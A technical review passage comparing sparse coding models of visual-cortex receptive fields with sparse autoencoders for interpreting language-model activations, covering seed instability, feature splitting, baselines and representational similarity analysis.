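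PCA had failed to explain the receptive fields that sparse coding reproduced. Its components for patches of natural images are waves that extend across the whole patch, and most resemble no known receptive field. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. These determine how much of each spatial frequency an image contains, but not how the frequencies line up, and an edge exists only where they line up. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with images that had the same mix of frequencies, randomly aligned. These images had lost their edges, but their PCA components looked the same as those of natural images. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that PCA produces such waves from smooth data in general.

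Sparse coding also predicts that when atoms overlap, a simple cell's output is not a purely linear function of the image, as Olshausen and Field note in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). In the example above, the first two atoms are inactive even though the patch overlaps them both. Overlap between atoms may therefore explain the weak nonlinearities observed in simple cells.

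### Other routes to the same filters

Olshausen and Field claimed that two goals, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They expected that some other goals would also be sufficient, and named statistical independence as a candidate.

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for filters whose outputs are as independent of one another as possible. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) describe it as a generalisation of PCA that drops the assumptions of Gaussian data and orthogonal directions. ICA also learns oriented filters from natural images, but it is not really a separate explanation from sparse coding. Olshausen and Field conjectured that independent outputs would also be sparse, and *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* treats methods that impose sparseness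 as members of the ICA family.

Other models are less closely related to sparse coding. In predictive coding, a network predicts its input and uses the error to correct itself. Such networks also learn edge-like filters from natural images. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, started with the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro (BCM) rule, under which a connection strengthens when the cell's activity is above a sliding threshold and weakens when it is below. They added a step that evens out contrast and proposed the result as a plausible model of how V1 receptive fields develop in newborn animals.

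Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why so many methods learn similar receptive fields. Sparse coding, ICA, the BCM rule and learning from spike timing can all be seen as versions of one rule, in which a connection changes according to its input multiplied by a nonlinear function of the cell's output. When they applied this rule to natural images, the shapes of the receptive fields depended strongly on the images and how they were filtered, but only modestly on the nonlinear function. Localised receptive fields did not require an overcomplete dictionary or sparse activity. The match with V1 is therefore good evidence that simple cells are adapted to the edges in natural scenes, but only weak evidence that the brain makes its code sparse.

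The efficiency argument is also uncertain. If V1 cells are selective for orientation because this removes redundancy from images, oriented filters should remove much more redundancy than PCA does. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) reports that earlier estimates of ICA's advantage ranged from insignificant to more than 100%.

Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, found that sparse coding models accounted for the receptive fields of animals reared with several kinds of abnormal visual input. This is a harder test than reproducing normal receptive fields, because the model has to predict how the cells change when the images change. But Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, report that a number of learning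 algorithms pass tests of this kind and also reproduce normal receptive fields in more than one sensory modality.

Hunt and colleagues also propose an experiment to test the role of sparsity. Animals would grow up seeing only visual noise in which each pixel varies independently and is occasionally very bright or dark. Sparse coding favours atoms close to single pixels for such images, so it predicts that the animals would develop markedly abnormal receptive fields. That result would count against theories in which the images have little influence on receptive fields. It would not distinguish sparse coding from ICA, which would also learn single pixels because they vary independently.

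More precise comparisons of shape might separate the theories. The dictionary's filters differ in detail from the cells' receptive fields. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors* cites a study by Ringach that found important differences between ICA components and macaque simple cells. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) say in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that most comparisons have been by eye. They instead took 250 macaque receptive fields and, for each one, found the model filter that fitted best after shifting, rotating and resizing. As a benchmark, they fitted each macaque receptive field with the other 249. The model did slightly but significantly worse than the benchmark. Running rival models through the same procedure would show whether any does better, but they left that to others.

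### Measuring sparseness in the cortex

Researchers can also measure how sparse V1 activity is. A common measure is

S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n), where A = (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n)

and r stands for n firing rates. If these are one cell's responses to n images, the result is lifetime sparseness. If they are the responses of n cells to one image, it is population sparseness. S is 0% when all the rates are equal and 100% when only one is above zero. In the worked example, the final coefficients (0, 0, 4.8) score 100%, and the ones without inhibition (2.8, 3.8, 4.8) score about 7%.

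In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant (2000) recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the animals movies that simulated the input a cell receives as the eyes jump around a natural scene, and varied the size of the picture. The smallest pictures covered only the classical receptive field, the area where a stimulus alone can make the cell fire. The largest were four times as wide and included the surrounding area, where a stimulus can only raise or lower the cell's response. Average lifetime sparseness rose from 41% for the smallest pictures to 62% for the largest, and responses became less alike from cell to cell. This fits the model well, since inhibition from neighbouring cells makes its code sparse.

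One of Vinje and Gallant's controls is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 22 neurons, responses to sequences of gratings were about as sparse as responses to the natural movies. They suggest that the oriented patterns in both may be responsible. If so, the responses are sparse because V1 cells are selective for orientation, which any of the rival models would also predict.

V1 activity was also sparse in later recordings. Tang and colleagues imaged many cells at once in awake monkeys and measured population sparseness directly (*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*), whereas earlier studies had mostly inferred it from single neurons. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports higher lifetime sparseness when animals explored a picture with their eyes than when the picture just appeared. But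 none of these studies had a reference value for how sparse an optimised code should be.

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, avoided this problem by testing how sparseness changes. They reasoned that if the cortex learns a sparse code, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience and less sparse under anaesthesia. Low doses of the anaesthetic isoflurane leave the input to the cortex mostly intact but disrupt the connections within it, including those that would carry the inhibition in the worked example. Their own sparse coding model showed both changes in sparseness.

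Berkes and colleagues measured sparseness in 15 ferrets aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Sparseness instead fell with age on all three of their measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. In three adult rats watching a movie filmed on a walk through woods, all three measures rose with the concentration of isoflurane, an anaesthetic. The researchers concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness, and that the high values in earlier studies probably reflected selective cells or the anaesthetic that most of those studies had used.

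The drop in firing rates under anaesthesia may confound the rat result. A cell that fires less leaves more of the 25-millisecond counting windows empty, and with random spiking, that alone raises lifetime sparseness. Zylberberg and DeWeese raised a different objection to the ferret result.

They trained a sparse coding network whose cells adjust their thresholds to keep a target firing rate. Activity started extremely sparse and became less so with training when the cells began with high thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, but it became sparser when they began with lower thresholds and less inhibition. The two networks ended up about equally sparse, and their receptive fields matched the macaque data equally well. In Olshausen and Field's original program, activity could also become more or less sparse with training, depending on the size of the initial random atoms. Small atoms need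 large coefficients, which the penalty discourages, so few coefficients are active until the atoms have grown.

This is a good reply to the argument from development, but if sparse coding is compatible with either trend, a rise in sparseness with age would not have supported the theory. Zylberberg and DeWeese also concede that the difference between awake and anaesthetised animals may be a problem for it. The finding that V1 neurons become more correlated with age may be another problem, because efficient coding should make them less correlated.

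### How many dimensions V1 uses

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, tested efficient coding, the broader idea from which sparse coding developed. Under efficient coding, the most efficient population would have uncorrelated responses, with variance spread evenly over as many dimensions as there are neurons. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the V1 of awake mice, showing some 2,800 natural images twice each. The variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n, and this pattern persisted when they removed the corresponding falloff from the images. They also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly, small changes to an image could produce very different responses. Mouse V1 therefore seemed to use as many dimensions as it could while still responding similarly to similar images.

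Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, traced part of this result to the estimator. Stringer and colleagues had shown each image twice to separate the response to the image from noise. But noise also tilts the directions along which their method measures variance. In simulations based on the same recordings, this made the falloff look slower than it was. With a method that avoids this bias, the falloff was gentle for the largest components and then about 20% steeper than 1/n. This steeper tail is their evidence for a lower-dimensional code. They also estimate that ten components hold about 30% of the variance, but an exact 1/n law over 10,000 dimensions gives the same share.

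Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions the visual code has. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that the eigenspectrum in macaques falls off at close to 1/n, but it used only 166 neurons and the estimator that Pospisil and Pillow criticise. In human brain scans, *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) found no limit to the number of dimensions. A 2026 conference abstract, *A Nonlinear Information-Theoretic Approach Reveals the Low Dimensionality of Visual Neural Codes*, argues that the number is low and suggests that linear measures such as PCA may overestimate it.

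The variances of the principal components and the distances between rows cannot show whether the code is sparse, because a rotation could spread each image's response from a few cells over most of them without changing either.

### From images to activations

Olshausen and Field fitted their atoms to photographs, while physiologists had measured receptive fields separately in animals. The atoms could have failed to match the receptive fields, as PCA's components did. An analyst of a language model fits the dictionary to the same activations it is supposed to explain, and so has no independent measurement to compare it with. A low reconstruction error and a small number of active atoms show that training met its objective. To repeat the vision study, the analyst would have to learn a dictionary from text alone and then look for its atoms in the model.

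Instead of making such a comparison, researchers usually ask whether people can interpret the atoms. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that sparse coding can recover the features a network represents if those features are sparse and add up linearly in its activations. They recommend using interpretability as a proxy for success because no one knows the true features.

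But an atom that is easy to interpret doesn't necessarily describe the system any better. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and others, which compared sparse word vectors with vectors from a standard method related to PCA. On a test of whether people could interpret the vectors, precision rose from 46% for the standard ones to 92% for the sparse ones. But the two kinds were about equally good at predicting people's behaviour and their brain activity in fMRI scans.

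## Checking a dictionary learned from a language model

Without an independent measurement to compare atoms with, an analyst can still retrain the dictionary and see whether the same atoms come back. The analyst can also change the dictionary's size, or test whether its atoms outperform simpler methods on any task. Researchers have run all of these checks on sparse autoencoders since 2025, and some atoms pass but a large share fail.

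### The equations and the analyst's choices

An SAE's encoder turns a row of activations x into a list of coefficients z, one per atom. The decoder then adds up the atoms in those amounts:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the atoms, each row of W_enc determines when one atom becomes active, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. In the original design σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

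‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many tokens. This has the same form as Olshausen and Field's objective with S(x) = |x|, which is called the L1 penalty. To stop the atoms from growing, trainers commonly fix every atom's length at 1. The penalty also shrinks coefficients that ought to be large, as it shrank 5 to 4.8 in the two-pixel example.

Later designs are meant to avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more atoms than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each atom and sets any coefficient below it to zero.

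All of these designs compute the coefficients in one pass, which makes them fast enough for billions of tokens but leaves out the competition between overlapping atoms in Olshausen and Field's program. Training can make up for some of that missing competition, because W_enc need not match W_dec.

The analyst must also choose a layer, the number of atoms, how many can be active at once (k), the training texts and a seed. Some values are common, but there is no agreed standard. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k, and Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 atoms on a single layer of GPT-2. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the atoms may be dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. The seed seems to be the least important choice, since it only sets the random starting weights.

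### Different atoms, equal fit

Suppose the rows for some inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four atoms of length 1, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. For example, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of the atom at 0 degrees plus 0.5 of the atom at 90 degrees.

If all four atoms are turned by 45 degrees, the same point is 0.97 of the atom at 45 degrees plus 0.26 of the atom at 315 degrees, and the reconstruction is again exact. Some points have a lower L1 penalty with the original dictionary and others with the turned one, but the coefficients add up to about 1.27 on average in both. If only one atom may be active, both dictionaries lose about 18% of the squared length. More points on the circle would not favor either dictionary, so the random seed determines which one training finds. Both dictionaries span the plane in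 which the points lie.

If the points were instead bunched at 0 and 90 degrees, the original dictionary would give sparser codes, because most points would need only one of its atoms. So whether an atom can be identified depends on the data as well as the method.

The example also shows a weakness in the usual way of comparing dictionaries. Researchers often count two atoms as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7. The nearest atoms in the two dictionaries here are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, so they would just count as the same. A threshold of 0.7 is strict in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because two random directions there usually have a cosine near zero, but it can be almost meaningless for atoms that share a plane.

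### What changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Because an SAE's atoms come out in no particular order, they matched the atoms of the two SAEs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the matching with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

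Training runs shared 42% of their atoms for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of about 32,000 atoms, and 30% for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B with 131,000 atoms. On Pythia, larger dictionaries and more active atoms per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose then increased the number of Pythia SAEs to nine, and about 35% of the atoms in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

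Many of these orphans looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.87 on a test of how well it predicts which texts activate the atom. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, but a reader who saw only the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the atom.

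In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each atom reappears. They called an atom stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of atoms were stable and 10% unstable. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model, layer type and dictionary size all differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

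They also tested how much the unstable atoms matter by removing them. Because unstable atoms are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, the team removed four times as many of them. Even so, this barely affected the reconstruction and raised the model's next-token loss only modestly, while removing the stable atoms did much more damage. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the written descriptions of unstable atoms and 11% of those of stable atoms, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

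This makes seed dependence less worrying for anyone who wants to know what a layer does on ordinary text. It is less reassuring for a safety researcher, who may be looking for behaviour that occurs on only a handful of tokens. Average loss is a poor measure of atoms that are active so rarely.

The unstable atoms seldom reappear individually, but the main directions in which they vary are similar from run to run, like the plane in the circle example, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a given atom in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability. In GPT-2, however, the unstable atoms fill about 60% of the available dimensions by the team's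 measure, so they share a subspace in a much looser sense than atoms in a plane do.

### What the usual scores miss

The seed also matters because the standard scores hardly constrain the atoms. Olshausen and Field found that even random atoms give a fairly sparse code. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They started each atom in a random direction and kept its cosine with that direction at 0.8 or above, so no atom could turn by more than about 37 degrees. They also tried freezing the atoms or the encoder completely.

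On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose atoms were constrained to stay close to their random starting points explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on predicting a concept from a few atoms, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on using atoms to edit the model's behaviour. If atoms can stay this close to random starting points and still score nearly as well, it is not surprising that different starting points lead to different dictionaries.

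Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs, giving each the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs between 7% and 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones.

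These features were active independently of one another, whereas real features are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the usual picture of superposition is incomplete for data with correlated features.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the number of atoms causes a different problem. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. They moved atoms from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. If an atom improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

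The larger dictionaries contained both new atoms and finer versions of existing ones. In the dictionary with 1,536 atoms, 657 atoms, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Researchers call the division of an atom into finer versions feature splitting. In an earlier study, an atom for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

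Splitting can be useful. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an atom for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Splitting can also produce an atom that detects the word "bank" in any context, from which the analyst learns little.

The sparsity penalty can also favour atoms that combine features, like the "red apple" atom in the toy table at the start. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and shape, needs two active atoms to describe a coloured shape. A dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one active atom. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn an atom for "blue square", even if the network represents blue and square separately.

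To look for atoms that combine simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a dictionary. It broke an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and like any SAE, it depends on a sparsity penalty and a random start. These results are good evidence that many atoms can be broken down, but weaker evidence that the SAE found the right parts.

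Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is s + t, where s stands for "starts with S", t stands for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with atoms s and t needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2. A single atom pointing along s + t reconstructs the activation equally well with a coefficient of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the single atom, which leaves the "starts with S" atom inactive on "short" but still active on other words that start with S.

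Someone who browses the texts that activate the "starts with S" atom will see only correct cases, and won't notice the ones the atom misses. To find these, Barez and colleagues recommend training a linear probe for the same concept and looking for inputs on which the probe responds and the atom does not. If another atom is active on those inputs and points partly in the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the feature.

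### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

The simplest remedy is a different sparsity rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
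| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the most stable atoms but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matches TopK's best reconstruction here with about a third as many unstable atoms, though it uses more atoms per token. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK, but another group found TopK more stable, possibly because the studies had different numbers of dead atoms. Longer training reduced the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

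Archetypal SAEs, proposed by Fel and colleagues in 2025, require each atom to be a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the activations, or close to such an average. Fel and colleagues reported dictionaries that were much more stable across training runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the stability came from how the atoms were initialised. The clustering gave the same centres every time, and each atom started at one of them, so two runs had identical dictionaries before training began.

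When Brzozowski and Chung started the archetypal SAEs from different random positions, the average distance between the two dictionaries (1 minus the cosine to the nearest atom) fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17. Brzozowski and Chung then started ordinary SAEs from the shared cluster centres and measured the distance after one-to-one matching. On Pythia-160M it was 0.11, compared with 0.17 for archetypal SAEs and 0.20 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. Restricting the atoms had made the dictionaries less stable and the reconstruction worse. These experiments cover only one layer of a small language model and one class of images, without a search for better settings, but they are enough to invalidate the original inference.

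Brzozowski and Chung also identified a problem with the cosine itself. Activations often lie far from the origin, so atoms placed among them all point in roughly the same direction. The cluster centres for Pythia had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after the researchers subtracted the mean activation. Two dictionaries can therefore look alike merely because the data were not centred.

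The same researchers, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), propose a remedy in *Aligned Training*. If an activation is a times an atom d, the atom's encoder row w gives it the coefficient a(w·d), so the reconstruction is exact only if w·d = 1. In ordinary SAEs, w·d is near zero for many atoms. Their method forces it to be 1 for every atom. This nearly eliminated dead atoms, which made up about 20% of a standard ReLU SAE with 4,096 atoms. It also made dictionaries trained from different seeds more similar throughout training. They tested the method on two models, the larger with 2 billion parameters.

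*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same atoms, reconstruct equally well and still activate different atoms on the same input. In the two-pixel patch, for example, 3 of the first atom plus 4 of the second gives the same result as 5 of the third. Nelson and colleagues therefore measure agreement between codes as well as between dictionaries. For each input, they divide the number of matched atoms active in both runs by the number active in either.

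Three changes are made to a TopK SAE, one after another. The first allows negative coefficients, so one atom can represent two opposite directions. The second pushes atoms that are active together towards right angles to each other. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps in which coefficients influence one another, much as the cells do in the sparse coding model of V1.

| Version | Agreement, artificial data | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
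|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Also with near-perpendicular atoms | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The full version is almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data, but on Pythia it is slightly less reproducible than the standard SAE. Its reconstruction on Pythia is the best of the four, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is the training process. Artificial data built to match a method's assumptions can show that the method works in principle, but checking whether it is stable in practice requires retraining it on real activations.

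Gerasimov and colleagues instead filter out unstable atoms. They pool the atoms from many runs, remove near-duplicates, build a new dictionary from the atoms that reappear most often, and train it briefly. The new dictionary explains nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and does about as well on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. This is probably the most practical remedy for anyone who has the compute for the extra runs, although it discards rare atoms by design.

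### Do the atoms beat simple baselines?

An unstable dictionary could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE atoms whose coefficients differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

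The team selected the best method on validation data, as a researcher would have to do before seeing the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores. Under normal conditions, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average result. They did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. Interpretable atoms should have had an advantage in these conditions, because a probe that already works with concepts has less to learn.

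SAE probes also generalised worse to altered inputs. One atom detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). On French translations of the texts, the score fell to 0.64, and the atom did not respond to the French phrase. Anyone who took the atom's label to mean the concept of a living room would have been misled.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explain how an earlier comparison could have favoured SAEs. SAE probes that used only the last token beat competing methods on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that used each atom's highest coefficient anywhere in the text won on 19.6% when the competing methods still used only the last token, but on 8.7% when those methods could also use the whole text. Similarly, an atom led the team to many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but they later found that logistic regression could identify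 them too. The atom was still the better classifier on the mislabelled sentences, so inspecting atoms can be a good way to find such problems.

One objection is that the SAEs may lack atoms for these particular concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations whose true features are known. For the 4,096 most common features, probes trained on the labels reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had the advantage of labels, but the result shows that SAEs miss information that is easy to read out. The newer SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on SAEBench but improved only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets.

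The best case for SAEs since then comes from steering, where a researcher fixes an atom's coefficient at a high value to push the model's output towards a concept. In the 2025 AxBench benchmark, SAEs steered worse than simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the atoms had poor labels. They matched atoms to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each atom. The results were close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but were still worse than those from asking the model to include the concept. Since they kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, this shows that some atoms steer well when labelled data help to find them, but not that a typical atom does.

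Logistic regression is therefore the better starting point for anyone who has labels and wants a detector. The case for SAEs is stronger when no one yet knows what to look for. That is also when it matters most whether training with another random seed would have produced the same atom.

### A procedure for checking a dictionary

The first step is to train several SAEs from different random weights. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE on a 2-billion-parameter model, so many groups could train five. Five runs are enough to identify the least reliable atoms but not to show that the rest are reliable, because an atom that reappears in 80% of runs still has a 41% chance of matching in all four of the others. The analyst should also say whether the order of the training data varied, because Paulo and Belrose held it fixed, so their figures omit that source of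 variation.

Next, the analyst should subtract the mean activation, match the atoms one to one and report the stable share at several cosine thresholds. Tracking the distance between runs from the start of training will show whether the dictionaries converged or began in the same place. The analyst should also report the share of dead atoms, since including or excluding them can change the result. It helps to train the same SAE on a randomly initialised network, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share collapsed.

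What the analyst can then claim depends on what the runs agree on:

| What recurs across runs | What the analyst can claim |
|---|---|
| The same atom, active on the same inputs | This training method reliably finds this direction, and its coefficient can serve as a measurement |
| The same atom, active on different inputs | The direction is reproducible, but whether it is active on a given input is not |
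| Only the subspace that a group of atoms spans | Activity varies within this subspace, and the individual atoms should not have separate names |
| Nothing, although a probe can read the concept | The layer contains the information, and the dictionary adds nothing to that claim |

Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds cannot reveal an error that every run makes. The sparsity penalty favours "blue square" and the absorbed "short" atom whatever the seed, so both could appear in every run. To catch such errors, the analyst has to change the dictionary's size and the sparsity rule, and compare important atoms with probes. The analyst should also test any atom that matters to the conclusion on texts unlike the training data, including texts in other languages. The "living room" atom might well have reappeared in every dictionary trained on English, and the problem with its label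 became clear only on the French texts.

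## Comparing representational geometries

An atom or neuron often has no counterpart in another dictionary, model or animal, so many analysts compare distances between responses instead. But a distance combines all the differences between two activity patterns, so it does not show which properties of the inputs caused them, and a property that causes large differences can hide one that causes small differences.

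### From responses to a correlation

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, introduced RSA as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Within each system, the analyst computes a dissimilarity for every pair of the n inputs, such as the Euclidean distance between their rows or 1 minus the correlation between them. These n(n − 1)/2 values form the system's representational dissimilarity matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' matrices.

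Each of the n inputs contributes to n − 1 entries of the table, so the entries are not independent and an ordinary significance test would be too lenient. Analysts instead shuffle the input labels in one system many times and count how often its shuffled table correlates with the other system's table at least as strongly as the original did.

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), a very influential early application of the method, compared how two monkeys and four people responded to 92 pictures of isolated objects. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 cells in inferotemporal cortex, and the human data came from fMRI measurements of 316 voxels (small volumes) in the same region of each person's brain. The 4,186 pairwise distances between responses to the pictures correlated at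 0.49 across the two species. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate objects.

The species also agreed to some extent on finer differences within these categories. The correlation was 0.51 among pairs of animate objects and 0.20 among pairs of inanimate objects, but it was not significant among the 12 human faces. The human early visual cortex and several simple models of image processing lacked the category clusters. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggested that primates may share a code for objects.

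### Noise, timing and the choice of distance

Noise makes response patterns look further apart than they are. Suppose each of P cells adds independent noise with variance σ² to its true response. The measured squared distance between two inputs is then, on average, the true squared distance plus 2Pσ². With 100 cells and a variance of 1, two inputs that evoke identical true responses have an average measured squared distance of 200.

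If the noise is the same for every input, it adds the same amount to every squared distance and does not favour any particular geometry. But responses to some inputs are noisier than others, perhaps because the experimenter showed them fewer times, and those inputs will look falsely distinctive. The usual cure is a cross-validated distance, which needs two separate measurements of each pattern:

d = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

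Here a₁ and b₁ are the responses to two inputs in the first run, and a₂ and b₂ are the responses in the second. The true difference appears in both brackets, so it contributes its squared length. The noise differs between runs, so its contribution averages to zero. Single estimates of d can be negative, but d is zero on average if the two inputs evoke identical responses apart from noise, which makes zero a meaningful baseline.

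The timing of a task can also bias the table. The blood-flow response that fMRI measures lasts many seconds, so the responses to successive events overlap and analysts have to separate them statistically. Their estimates for events close in time then have correlated errors. If A always comes before B and B before C, these errors alone can produce a table that resembles the structure of the task. Cai, Schuck, Pillow and Niv described this bias in 2019 and proposed a Bayesian method for reducing it. Randomising the order of events, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did, makes the bias less systematic. Cross-validation also helps if errors in different runs are independent.

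The choice of distance can also change which model best matches a set of responses. Suppose three inputs evoke the responses A = (1, 1), B = (3, 3) and C = (1, 0). By Euclidean distance, A is much closer to C (1.0) than to B (2.8). By cosine distance, which ignores the overall strength of a response, A and B are identical and C differs from both. A model that treats A and C as alike therefore matches these responses better by Euclidean distance, while one that treats A and B as alike matches them better by cosine distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Soni and others in which the choice of measure could profoundly change which models seemed most like the brain.

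### Different systems with the same geometry

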